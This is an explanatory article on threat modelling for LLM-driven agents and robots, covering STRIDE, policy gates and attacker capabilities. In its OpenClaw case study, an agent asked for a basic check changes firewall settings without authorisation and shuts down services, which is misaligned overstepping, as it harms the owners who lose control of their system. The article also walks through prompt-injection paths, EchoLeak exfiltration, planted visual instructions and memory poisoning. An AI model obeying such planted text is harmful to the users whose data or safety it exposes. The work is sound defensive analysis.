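# Threat modelling for autonomous systems in which a generative model proposes actions

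## What a threat model is, and what changes when a model proposes the actions

A threat model is a structured account of how a system could come to harm and what its owners will do about it. It states what they want to protect, from whom and how, and how much risk they accept once those protections are in place. Engineers have built threat models of ordinary software for decades, and now also need them for autonomous systems in which a generative model, usually a large language model, writes a plan, a command or a piece of code, and other software checks that output and carries it out. Examples include office agents that read mail and move files, and a ground robot that gets its plans from a cloud-hosted language model.

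The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which fifteen practitioners signed, reduces threat modelling to four questions: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did it do enough? A teaching chapter from the University of Wisconsin breaks the first question into the system's users, active components, data and trust boundaries. The reason to start there, according to Shostack's *Threat Modeling*, is that a team that begins with the architecture can focus on the systems that matter most, instead of reacting to whatever a penetration test finds.

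### The vocabulary

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads the invoices its suppliers email and pays them. An asset is anything whose loss or damage would hurt someone, such as the money in the company's account. A trust boundary is a line in the system diagram where data passes between parties that do not trust each other equally. The agent's prompt (the text the model receives) crosses one when the company sends it to a commercial cloud model, an example from the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a living guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP. A threat actor is a person or system that could cause harm, and the threat model describes its access, abilities and aims. One such actor is a supplier who can send invoices, cannot log in to anything, and wants to be paid twice. A control is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a rule that blocks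 payments to accounts not on an approved list. Residual risk is the harm that remains possible when all the controls work as designed. For example, the rule would still allow a payment to an approved supplier that bills for goods it never shipped.

Owners can reduce a risk with controls, transfer it (to an insurer, say), avoid it by dropping the feature, or accept it. By the OWASP AI Exchange's standard, a system is secure enough when its owners have dealt with every identified risk in one of these ways. The choice depends on the setting. For example, an agent that reads untrusted documents can in theory be manipulated, but its owners don't have to act on that threat if their only worry is a leak of company data and the agent has no channel for sending data out.

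### The path of an action

The OWASP AI Exchange counts a system as agentic when a model's output can specify actions that no human approves individually. This covers systems ranging from a camera that opens a door to an agent that plans and acts in a loop. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequence as a move from harmful output to harmful action, since the agent may open a file, fetch a credential or transfer money before any human reviewer steps in. Any checks between the model's output and its effect therefore matter a good deal.

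The model's inputs include the user's request and the documents, web pages, tool results and stored memory that the software gathers into the prompt. Anyone who can get text into the prompt can interfere, even without an account on the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the model treats material it was given to read as an instruction.

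The model uses these inputs to propose an action, such as paying €4,000 to a particular account. Whoever trained or hosts the model could have tampered with it. The step can also fail without any interference, for example if the model misreads the amount.

So far the proposed action is only text. The orchestrator, the software that turns proposals into commands or tool calls, has to interpret that text. Someone who knows the orchestrator's parsing rules can look for text that gets past them in an unexpected form. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reduces this problem by letting the planner submit typed records (an operation from a fixed list, full file paths, typed arguments), so the later check never has to parse command-line syntax.

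The gate then compares the action with a policy and either allows it, refuses it or asks a human. An insider who can edit the policy can make the gate allow any action, and an attacker can mislead the human or overwhelm them with requests. An approved action goes to the component that executes it, which is the bank interface in this example and would be a motor controller in a robot. A network adversary between the gate and that component could alter or resend an approved command, and someone with access to the disk could replace an approved file before it runs.

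Meanwhile, a monitor watches the actions or the state of the system and can raise an alarm or trigger a stop. An attacker can cut off its data or flood it with false alarms. The log comes last, and whoever administers the storage could edit or delete it. Designers therefore prefer an append-only log, in which any change to an earlier entry can be detected, often through hash chains.

Real designs merge some of these steps. Jing's design has four roles: a planner, a policy gate, an executor, and an auditor that reviews the ledger on a schedule. In Sterling (2026), *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, many agents submit proposed changes to one "meta-agent", which decides on each and writes exactly one log entry per decision. Sterling justifies the single decision point with an example. Two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one may spend $45,000 and the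 other $60,000. Either purchase alone fits the budget. If each agent checks only its own part of the accounts and both buy at once, the system overspends by $5,000 without breaking any local rule.

### One stream of text, and no fixed answer

Much of this path would look familiar in any payment system, but two assumptions of ordinary security engineering no longer hold at the model.

Ordinary software can keep instructions separate from data, though it did not always do so. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) cites the telephone network as the precedent. Control commands once travelled on the same channel as voices, so a caller could control the switch by whistling. Sending commands on a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s, fixed this. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers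 prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the user's text as a command.

A language model has no equivalent of parameterised queries. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's invoice as one sequence of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and it only predicts the next token. Labels that mark where the developer's text ends are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them. This is why David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

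Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state this point as a theorem. If trusted and untrusted text share one stream, and the system tells them apart only by their content, then there is some text an attacker could write that the model will treat as a trusted instruction with a probability above zero. The same holds for a second model that screens the stream for attacks. Their proof is only a sketch, and the theorem does not show how hard such text is to find. They grant that training can lower the success rate of attacks, but they argue that it cannot guarantee that attacks will fail.

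The other lost assumption is repeatability. With most software, a test that passes today will pass tomorrow on the same input. Jing gave 150 cases, five times each, to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, with the temperature (the setting for deliberate randomness) at zero and an instruction to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Repeated answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. The models also let through 349 of 447 dangerous operations, though Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an unattended agent may grant its own request. Both results come from a single-author preprint with its own set of cases, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other systems. It still seems safe to conclude that testing a model yields a failure rate, and that even a low rate is little reassurance where a single bad payment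 does the damage.

### The model as an untrusted proposer

Designers of these systems treat the model's output as untrusted, whoever or whatever shaped it, just as web developers treat what a visitor types into a form. Sterling's threat model assumes the agents may propose anything, whether through error, injection or deliberate hostility. Jing goes further and assumes that the agent is the adversary.

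Bhattarai and Vu give the arrangement a compact form. The model may choose only from a finite list of action types. A function outside the model, containing no language model, maps each proposal to a verdict:

σ(action, parameters, context) → allow or deny

The context includes the user's identity and the sensitivity of the data. If σ is deterministic, correctly built, and checks every call to a privileged tool before it runs, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that σ denies. An invoice containing injected instructions can still lead the model to suggest a bad action, but it cannot cause a payment that σ forbids.

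*CAGE* (2026) reports that untrusted display text changed one Qwen model's proposals at a rate of 0.80 to 0.83, and that without a gate, unsafe actions went ahead at rates between 0.85 and 1.00. With a typed gate, the display text changed no outcomes. The design almost guarantees this result, because the gate decides from typed fields alone and never reads the display text. The tests confirm that this separation held in the implementation, but they do not establish whether the typed fields were true.

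A design that distrusts the model has to trust other components instead. Bhattarai and Vu say theirs relies on the parser for proposed actions, the policy engine, the component that labels data and checks where it flows, the adapters that turn approved actions into tool calls, and the append-only log. Jing's results likewise assume that the agent cannot modify the gate, the policy file or the ledger. An attacker who can tamper with any of these does not need to fool the model.

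*KAIJU* (2026) divides trust so that no one party holds all of it. A tool's author declares how much impact the tool can have, a separate authority grants access to resources, and the model has no part in either decision.

Protecting these parts from tampering does not make them correct. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing such policies, gives two examples. A gate cannot enforce a rule that nobody put in the policy. And if someone has compromised the company's address directory, a gate that looks up the recipient there will approve the wrong address. Sterling likewise acknowledges that the system will enforce a badly written rule, including its mistakes.

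Even a perfect gate would allow some harms. The guarantee in the *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) covers which consequential actions occur, in what order and how often. It excludes data leaks through permitted actions and what the paper calls approval laundering, where a human approves a malicious file or plan. Owners have to list both as residual risks and decide whether to accept them. David C proposes a strict test, which is to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call and, if the remaining risk is then intolerable, to consider that the task may not suit a language model.

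### STRIDE and the threat actors

To work out what can go wrong, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that came out of Microsoft in the late 1990s. Its six letters stand for six kinds of threat, and a team asks whether any of them applies to each component and data flow. For the invoice agent, the answers might look like this.

| Category | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acting under a false identity | A thief uses the agent's stolen credentials to call the bank interface directly |
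| Tampering | Altering data or code without permission | Someone adds an account to the approved list that the gate reads |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | A payment goes out, and the log does not show who or what authorised it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | Hidden text in an invoice leads the model to email customer records to a stranger |
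| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A flood of enormous invoices uses up the model's quota, and real payments stop |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that nobody granted | A supplier who may only send invoices gets the agent to change payment settings |

The last row shows a confused deputy, a component with more rights than the person directing it. Agents are prone to this because they often hold broad permissions and act on text that outsiders wrote.

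STRIDE predates language models, and OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) warns that practitioners must extend such methods or map them to AI-specific weaknesses. STRIDE is poorly suited to one of the seventeen threats that OWASP lists, in which an agent takes harmful or disallowed steps towards its goal without any malicious input. Nobody has spoofed or tampered with anything, so a team that looks only for attackers will miss it.

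STRIDE also doesn't specify who would carry out each threat. For the systems described here, most threat actors fall into three classes. Insiders misuse access the organisation has given them, as when an administrator loosens the gate's policy. People who plant adversarial content need no access to the system, because they can put the content where the model, or the person approving its actions, will read it. Network adversaries can read, alter, insert, replay, delay or block messages between components. The threat model also needs an entry with no threat actor, for cases where the generative model fails on its own.

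## Mapping the system and tracing threats across its boundaries

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, applied the same approach to a ground robot that takes tasks in plain language and gets its plans from a cloud-hosted language model. An injected instruction could make the robot hit something or enter a restricted area, so they count safe movement as a security goal, alongside the usual confidentiality, integrity and availability. Like Sterling and Jing, they treat the model's output as untrusted.

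### The robot as a diagram

A data flow diagram shows a system's outside parties, processes and data stores, with arrows for the data that moves between them. Nagaraja and colleagues first drew a coarse diagram of the robot's system. They then split the system's busiest part, the edge server (a computer near the robot that coordinates the planning), into five processes and three stores.

A human operator types a task into the operator interface. The prompt builder combines the task with a description of the scene, the state of earlier work from session memory, and safety rules from a store of prompts and policies. The model client sends the prompt to the cloud model, which returns a plan. The orchestrator matches each step of the plan to a skill in its library and sends commands to the robot over a wireless link. Meanwhile, a vision encoder turns the robot's sensor data, and video from a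 separate fixed camera, into scene descriptions for the next prompt. An outside service supplies information such as maps or weather, either to the orchestrator or directly to the cloud model.

The diagram has two trust boundaries. One encloses the edge server, whose parts share a host and an administrator. The other encloses the robot, with its sensors, onboard computer and controller. The operator, the cloud model, the fixed camera, the outside service and the physical surroundings are outside both. Data crosses a boundary in six places. In the table, "enters" and "leaves" refer to the edge server, except in the last row, where they refer to the robot.

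| Crossing | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and edge server | Tasks in plain language | Status reports and alerts |
| Cloud model and edge server | Plans and tool calls | Prompts containing the task, scene, session history and safety rules |
| Fixed camera and edge server | Video of the workspace | Nothing |
| Outside service and edge server, or outside service and cloud model | Maps, weather and knowledge-base entries, sometimes only as part of the model's plan | Queries, which may contain mission details |
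| Robot and edge server | Sensor data and reports on completed actions | Movement commands |
| Surroundings and robot | Whatever the sensors pick up | Physical movement |

Each design needs its own diagram. If the language model ran on the robot itself, attackers on the network could no longer reach the prompts in transit, but all the processing would depend on one small computer. A drone is harder to physically tamper with than a ground robot, but its radio link covers a longer distance and false GPS signals are a bigger concern.

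### STRIDE at each crossing

A team can apply STRIDE to each box in the diagram or to each exchange between boxes. Nagaraja and colleagues used the second approach, called STRIDE per interaction, because security assumptions change where data crosses a boundary. At each crossing, they considered the data in transit and the components at both ends. The standard scheme reduces the work a little because it applies all six categories to processes, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to data flows, and only spoofing and repudiation to outside parties.

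For candidate attacks they drew on three public catalogues. MITRE ATT&CK covers attacks on networks and computers, MITRE ATLAS covers attacks on machine learning, and OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications covers risks such as prompt injection. At the crossing between the edge server and the cloud model, the six categories produce threats like these:

- Spoofing: an attacker corrupts the address records that the edge server uses to find the model, and the server connects to a fake one.
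- Tampering: someone on the network replaces a safe plan with a harmful one.
- Repudiation: the provider supplies no cryptographic proof of what its model returned, so nobody can later show where a plan came from.
- Information disclosure: the prompt puts mission details, scene descriptions and safety rules into one package, which the provider may keep.
- Denial of service: an attacker floods the connection, or crafted text sets off recursive tool calls that tie up the model client and run up the bill.
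- Elevation of privilege: the model client unpacks a reply carelessly, and a crafted reply runs code on the edge server.

Even without an attacker, the model may return a well-formed but unsafe plan across this boundary, such as full speed in a confined space. STRIDE handles threats without an attacker badly. Nagaraja and colleagues classify this threat as tampering, and they probably listed it because they had decided in advance not to trust the model.

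Data coming back from the robot needs as much attention as the commands sent to it. If an attacker changes a report so that a failed avoidance manoeuvre looks successful, the orchestrator will plan the next step using the wrong position for the robot. Altered status reports can also hide unsafe behaviour from the operator, the one person who might have stopped it.

Some attacks need no network access. An attacker can place a specially printed patch where the robot's cameras will see it, shift the robot's estimated position with false GPS signals, or create phantom obstacles for its laser scanner. Sound at the right frequency can falsify its motion sensor's readings. Nagaraja and colleagues also cite a demonstration in which hardware inserted between a camera and its processor changed the images before any software could check them.

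Their main finding from this exercise is that conventional network threats, attacks on perception and prompt attacks can occur at the same boundary crossings. At the wireless link, for example, an attacker can alter commands in transit, distort sensor data so that the vision encoder mistakes one object for another, or leave the link untouched and let it carry a picture of planted text to the model. All three kinds of attack can also occur at the fixed camera. At the crossings with the operator, the cloud model and the outside service, the analysis lists network and prompt attacks but none on perception.

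This affects how a team divides the work. A network engineer might encrypt and authenticate the wireless link, which would prevent anyone from altering the pictures in transit, but the link would still deliver a genuine picture of a malicious sign.

### From an input to a movement

Nagaraja and colleagues traced three attacks from an outside input to an unsafe movement, because examining each boundary crossing separately does not show how a problem at one causes harm at another.

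The shortest attack path starts with a malicious operator, or someone using a stolen account, who submits a task containing text crafted to override the safety rules. The interface checks only the form of the task, so the text gets through. The prompt builder adds the scene, the session history and the rules, and the model client sends everything to the cloud. If the crafted text overrides the rules, the model returns a plan that directs the robot towards an obstacle or a restricted area. The orchestrator finds a skill for each step and sends the commands that move the robot.

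This attack works because the system has no independent check on whether a plan is safe. The interface cannot evaluate the meaning of a request, and the prompt builder and model client pass on what they receive. The orchestrator checks only the plan's syntax, so safety depends entirely on the model not following text that an attacker wrote to defeat it.

Nagaraja and colleagues draw this as an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the conditions for reaching it. The attack succeeds only if the instruction gets into the system, the model turns it into an unsafe plan, and nothing stops the plan before the orchestrator sends it. A defender can therefore stop the attack by reliably preventing any one of these conditions.

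An attacker needs no account to place text in view of the fixed camera. The vision encoder includes that text in the scene description, which goes into the prompt, where the cloud model may treat the text as an instruction. Nagaraja and colleagues use the term cross-modal translation for this property, in which a visual input on one side of the system becomes a language instruction on the other. A misleading image would cause an older robot to mislabel an object, but it can change this robot's whole plan because the model reads the scene description and the operator's task as one stream.

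The last attack starts where the edge server cannot monitor it. While working on a plan, the cloud model queries an outside knowledge base through the provider's own tools. An attacker who controls that knowledge base has added an entry stating that an updated site policy suspends obstacle avoidance in this zone, and the model returns a plan that follows the entry. The edge server receives the plan but no record of the query, so it cannot check the source. The exchange lacks mediation because no component under the owner's control handles it. Routing every lookup through the edge server would restore mediation, but the server would still need a way to recognise a false policy.

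All three attacks pass through the orchestrator just before the wireless link, so the orchestrator is the obvious place for a gate. But the gate would need information that the attacker has not corrupted. If it took obstacle positions from the vision encoder, altered video could lead it to approve a dangerous route.

A single injection may also affect more than one planning cycle. If the planted text is saved in session memory or among the stored policies, the prompt builder will retrieve it again in later cycles.

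Nagaraja and colleagues did this analysis on paper and name a test on a physical robot as a next step. They support the attack through the operator's instruction by citing RoboPAIR and BadRobot, two projects that got language-model-controlled robots to perform harmful physical actions. They support the other two attacks by citing published demonstrations of injection through images and through retrieved text. This evidence makes the attacks plausible, but it does not show how often any of them would succeed against this particular design. The missing safety check also depends on the architecture they chose to draw, since a robot whose controller enforces its own speed limit would already have part of one.

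The scope also excludes poisoned training data, compromise of the model's supply chain, and attackers who start with privileged access, such as an administrator who rewrites the stored safety rules. This last exclusion is slightly inconsistent, since the list of threats includes someone with maintenance access who replaces the robot's firmware. A team that borrows this analysis should still add other insider threats.

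### When every step is permitted

A common objection to STRIDE is that a review can pass every component of an agent and still miss the attack. Schneider (2026) makes this objection in *Threat modeling agentic AI* using EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. As Schneider describes it in *Every Component Passed Review*, the attack began with an email containing invisible text, which nobody had to open. Days later the user asked Copilot to summarise recent emails, and the retrieval step added the message to the prompt. The model followed the hidden text and wrote an image link whose web address contained the contents of a sensitive email. The user's browser sent those contents out when it tried to load the image.

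Each part looks sound when reviewed separately. The mailbox requires authentication, the retrieval step filters what it fetches, only authorised users can reach the model, and the tool connectors check permissions. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by a co-lead of OWASP's agentic Top 10, gives a similar example. A tool accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker gets the agent to treat current records as old, and the agent deletes them and emails a summary to an outsider, using only tools it is permitted to use.

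Schneider keeps STRIDE but applies it to the whole path. A reviewer who examines only the retrieval step will find nothing wrong with fetching an email, but one who follows the data from a stranger's message to a stranger's server will easily see the information disclosure. He presents this as an addition to ordinary threat modelling, which he thinks still works for individual components.

The objection seems right about reviews that examine one box at a time. It applies less to the approach used for the robot, because a reviewer who examines each boundary crossing would have to ask what an assistant may send to an arbitrary web address, even without thinking of the malicious email. Nagaraja and colleagues nonetheless concede that crossings alone do not capture how an attack spreads, so they also traced paths.

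Tracing every path is impractical because there are too many. An agent with ten tools can make 10,000 different sequences of four calls. In Schneider's method, the team sorts the system into five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents), follows realistic attacks from each entry point through the zones, and draws attack trees only for the riskiest attacks. The team will still miss attacks that start at an entry point it hasn't identified.

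He adds a check that does not require listing paths, the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". A session is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The robot's planning system has all three. Its prompts contain mission details, its camera and outside service supply untrusted content, and the model can send queries through the provider's tools. The check would flag the possible leak but not a collision, since a robot can do physical damage without sending any data out.

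Attack trees can also be used to estimate roughly how likely an attack is to succeed. Schneider's talk suggests giving each control a bypass rate, using the examples of a classifier that blocks about 85% of injections and a guardrail that blocks about 70%. If an attack had to get past both and their failures were independent, it would succeed with probability 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. Assuming independence probably makes this estimate too low, because text reworded to get past one filter may well get past another.

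The case for tracing paths rests mostly on Schneider's experience as a consultant and on incidents whose steps are now known. EchoLeak is easy to trace in hindsight, but his examples don't show whether a team using his method would have found it beforehand.

### Lists, layers and an extra letter

Other approaches help a team decide which threats to look for once it has a diagram. OWASP's guide to agentic threats follows no set method, on the grounds that a method can put newcomers off. It leads the reader to the relevant threats through questions about the system, such as whether the agent works out its own steps towards a goal and whether it relies on stored memory.

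For the robot, the answer to the memory question is yes, which leads to the threat of memory poisoning. OWASP's example is a travel agent whose memory an attacker fills with a false pricing rule, until it books chartered flights as free. The robot's equivalent would be a false note in session memory that a zone is clear of people. The guide also warns that an agent can combine tools in ways that get around the restrictions on each one, which is the problem Schneider describes, but it does not trace how a threat would move through a particular system.

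OWASP (2025) also released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and revised the longer taxonomy to match. The entries, which OWASP says it wrote in response to real incidents, include goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of inherited privileges and memory poisoning. Nagaraja and colleagues used the older list for language-model applications. With the agentic list, they would have had at least one more threat to consider for the robot, "human-agent trust exploitation", in which a person approves something harmful because the agent's report sounds authoritative. In Sotiropoulos's example, an agent reports that it has verified a supplier payment, but a poisoned memory entry has influenced the check. A robot operator who reads that the route is clear could be misled in much the same way. The entries on messages between agents and on failures that spread between them matter less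 for a single robot.

Schneider describes a mapping that OWASP published in May 2026 between the ten risks on the list and the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. After tracing an attack, a team can use the mapping to find relevant requirements. The mapping includes a warning that a relevant requirement may not be sufficient, so meeting it does not prove that the attack will fail.

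Huang (2025) published MAESTRO in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The framework organises the search for threats by seven layers of technology: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. A team assigns its components to the layers, looks up the threats listed for each layer, and then looks for attacks that move between layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the model's next update. The team then ranks the risks, plans controls, and keeps monitoring.

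Applying MAESTRO to the robot would raise issues that the diagram leaves out. Its evaluation and observability layer covers attacks on monitoring tools, and the robot's diagram contains no monitor. Its foundation-model layer covers backdoors and poisoned training data, both of which Nagaraja and colleagues excluded. However, none of the seven layers is devoted to sensors or motors. The framework lists inputs crafted to fool a model, but a team that relied on its layers alone could easily overlook a jammed wireless link that leaves a robot carrying out its last command.

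Dividing a system into layers also does not show who might attack it or what they can reach. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) applies MAESTRO to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. It had to add four threat actors, eleven places to attack, eighteen capabilities and six attacker goals to produce a catalogue of 48 threats. It also analyses five deployment designs separately, because the same weakness can have different consequences in each. For instance, if the buyer's and merchant's agents share a tool server, an attacker who takes over that server can influence both sides of the sale.

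*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, context poisoning and unsafe use of tools. Prompt attacks on the robot would fit more clearly here than under "tampering". The category is less helpful for a model that produces a dangerous plan without being attacked, because it is still defined as a kind of attack.

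ASTRIDE also automates threat modelling. Three vision-language models each read an architecture diagram and propose threats, and a further language model combines their answers into one threat model. Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 synthetic records, two thirds to train the three vision-language models and the rest to validate and test them. A good score on such data would show that the models reproduce the labels in generated diagrams, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can find a threat in a real system that an experienced reviewer would miss.

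### Does any method find more threats?

Claims that the newer frameworks do better are easier to find than tests of them. Huang argues that STRIDE does not adequately cover attacks on machine learning or the unpredictable behaviour of autonomous agents. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) also call STRIDE inadequate in *Securing Agentic AI*, where they apply MAESTRO to a prototype agent that monitors a computer network. They tested the agent by replaying traffic to overload it and, in a second attack, by altering the historical log file that served as its memory. Both attacks degraded its performance, with delayed updates and a heavier computing load.

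These results confirm that the two threats were real, but they provide little evidence for the claim about STRIDE. An overload attack is denial of service and altering a file is tampering, so a competent STRIDE review could have found either threat.

In the only direct comparison, Aviv and colleagues ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply STRIDE to a system description, five times on the payments protocol. Together the runs covered 32 of the 48 threats in the MAESTRO-based catalogue, fully or in part. This is some evidence that a quick automated STRIDE pass misses threats that a longer analysis with MAESTRO finds.

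The comparison is weak evidence about the methods themselves. The researchers used their own catalogue as the answer key, so the score could not penalise MAESTRO for missing threats that were not in the catalogue. A language model judged the matches. The comparison also set an automated tool against a detailed human study, and the extra effort may explain the gap just as well as the choice of framework. The comparison left out ASTRIDE because Aviv and colleagues found no public materials that would let them reproduce it.

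A longer list of threats is not necessarily better, either. Aviv and colleagues rated only eight of their 48 as high risk, and those are the eight for which they built working attacks. A fair test of the methods would give comparable teams the same system and the same time, assign each team a method, and check their findings against attacks that succeed on the running system. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Until someone does, teams have better reason to choose a method for the questions it raises about their system than for the number of threats it produces.

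## Choosing the actor classes, including the case with no attacker

A list of threats at each boundary crossing doesn't show who could carry them out. Most controls depend on what these people can do, so describing them by capability is more useful than describing them by motive, as disgruntled employees or criminal gangs. For example, a signature check on the robot's movement commands stops only people who lack the signing key, whatever their motive.

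### What each actor can do

A team can separate its actors by asking what each one knows and what each one can read, write, sign, delay and approve. The answers should include what an actor can't do. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) assumes that adversaries can read content, plant it where an agent will retrieve it, manipulate tool output, and try to replay or forge credentials, but that they can't forge a signature without the key or alter a sealed log entry without detection. A team that borrows this design therefore has to find out who in its own organisation holds the keys.

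For the robot, the comparison might be between an insider who administers the edge server and a network adversary who has access to the wireless link.

| | Insider | Content author | Network adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Prompts, safety rules, session memory and logs | Nothing inside the system | Unencrypted messages on the link |
| Write | Stored rules, session memory and the gate's policy | Signs in view of a camera, or entries in an outside knowledge base | Messages that the receiver doesn't authenticate |
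| Sign | Anything the server's keys can sign | Nothing | Nothing, but it may resend a message that someone else signed |
| Delay | Any service on the server | Little, except by giving the model extra work | Any message on the link, encrypted or not |
| Approve | Plans, if the job includes approving them | Nothing, but the content may mislead the person who approves | Nothing |
| Know | How the checks work and when people are watching | Public information, plus whatever trial and error reveals | The timing and size of messages, even encrypted ones |

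The content author's column is nearly empty, but if planted text takes over the model's output, its author can use whatever the model can use. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) makes this the central assumption of a security design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers: "we grant the attacker the agent." The paper assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every later tool call and its arguments. A team that accepts this should fill in the content author's column twice, for before and after the injection. In the second version, someone who taped a sign to a wall can command any movement that the orchestrator will pass on.

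*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds persistence to the description, meaning whether an attacker gets one attempt or can keep coming back. A visitor who holds up one sign has to guess the right wording, while a cleaner who passes the camera every night can try a new sign each time and watch what the robot does. Chu also assigns a trust level to each of six kinds of actor, from the developer at the top to the environment that the agent reads from at the bottom. These levels don't rank the actors by danger. A dishonest operator and a tampered software package expose different parts of the system and need different controls.

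### Who is on the published lists

Published lists of adversaries are a useful check on a team's own list, but they differ from one another more than their wording suggests. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) surveys attacks on agents that use tools. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) proposes a firewall that inspects traffic between users, models and tools. The table compares their lists with those of Tallam and Podala Narasimha.

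| List | Who or what is on it | Who counts as an insider | What it assumes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghantanha | Outsiders who prompt the agent, content providers, supply-chain attackers, insiders, compromised outside services | A developer or anyone else with direct access to prompts, secrets or configuration | For the most part, developers with bad intentions |
| Tallam | Malicious or compromised users, content sources, compromised tools, malicious agents, insiders | Someone with legitimate elevated authority | Compromise of the component that rules on actions, inaccurate model output, denial of service |
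| Podala Narasimha | Content injection, malicious tool servers, malicious generated code, insiders, benign failure | A low-privilege user who tries to get more from the agent than their own rights allow | Compromise of the gateway, policy engines or identity provider, and attacks during model training |
| Vendrell Farreny and colleagues | Outsiders who haven't logged in, insiders, automated bots, and a mixed group that includes poisoned content and unsafe agents | Any logged-in user who is malicious or whose account someone has taken over | Unprotected message channels, and an identity provider that gets identities wrong |

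Who counts as an insider for the robot depends on which list a team uses. The operator who types in tasks can be an insider for Podala Narasimha and for Vendrell Farreny and colleagues, but for Dehghantanha only if the operator can also edit the stored prompts or settings. The administrator of the edge server is an insider for Dehghantanha and Tallam. Podala Narasimha's list has no entry for that administrator, because the design trusts the policy engines and gateway that the administrator would control.

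When someone claims that a design covers insiders, it matters which insiders they mean. A gate that checks each request against the requester's permissions can stop an operator who sends the robot into a restricted area, but not an administrator who edits the list of restricted areas.

Security specialists also disagree about what "insider" means. Martin and Mercer (2025) note in *I'm Sorry Dave* that the UK government's technical authority for personnel security changed its definition in 2023. An insider used to be a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. The new definition covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or knowledge, so every employee is an insider and the few who are dangerous are "insider threats". Under the older definition, a thief with a stolen password is not an insider, because nobody gave the thief access.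 That distinction is worth keeping because a second login check may stop the thief but not an employee who can pass it.

The insider in Dehghantanha's survey is also less hostile than the name implies. The survey mentions that an insider could deliberately disable logging or sandboxing, but it mostly covers unintentional flaws and assumes a well-meaning developer who isn't a security expert, so it is more useful for modelling mistakes than sabotage.

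None of the four lists has a separate entry for someone who alters or delays messages in transit. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues assume that TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic, protects the channels. This is a reasonable simplification for a service in a data centre, because TLS prevents an attacker on the network from reading or changing messages unnoticed. But TLS can't guarantee delivery, so an attacker could still block or delay a stop command sent to a robot over a wireless link.

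Every threat model has to leave something out, and these papers mostly state their omissions. A team could still make the mistake of copying the list of adversaries without the assumptions that go with it.

### Harm with no attacker

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names three adversaries for OpenClaw, an agent that people direct through instant messages and that can run system commands: someone who plants content, someone who tampers with the agent's plugins, and a malicious user on a shared installation. One of the paper's case studies involves none of these adversaries. A user asked for a basic security check, and the agent made tool calls that each seemed justified at the time, but it changed firewall settings without authorisation and shut down services until the whole system was unreachable.

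Harm without an attacker can come from error or from overreach. A robot's model makes an error if it misreads a distance and plans a route through a shelf. It overreaches if it finds a corridor blocked during a delivery and plans a route through an area the operator never authorised. Podala Narasimha's entry for "benign failure" covers model error, hallucination and feedback loops, such as an agent that keeps restarting the same servers. Chu describes a slower form called drift, in which behaviour worsens over many sessions and no single input is the cause. Detecting drift could require comparing behaviour across hundreds of sessions.

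A team could argue that the case with no attacker does not need a separate entry, because a gate that treats the model as untrusted will block a forbidden command whether an attacker or a misreading produced it.

The argument holds for the gate, but it doesn't cover the decisions a team makes before it builds one. If the team worries only about attackers, the obvious way to reduce risk is to keep untrusted content away from the model. Podala Narasimha cites Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which fits a robot better than Willison's trifecta because its third condition includes changing things as well as communicating externally. But a session with no untrusted input would pass the check, and the model could still send the robot into a shelf. A team that believes no attacker can reach a system may also decide that the system needs fewer controls, and two incidents in 2026 show how bad the results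 can be.

### Two incidents from 2026

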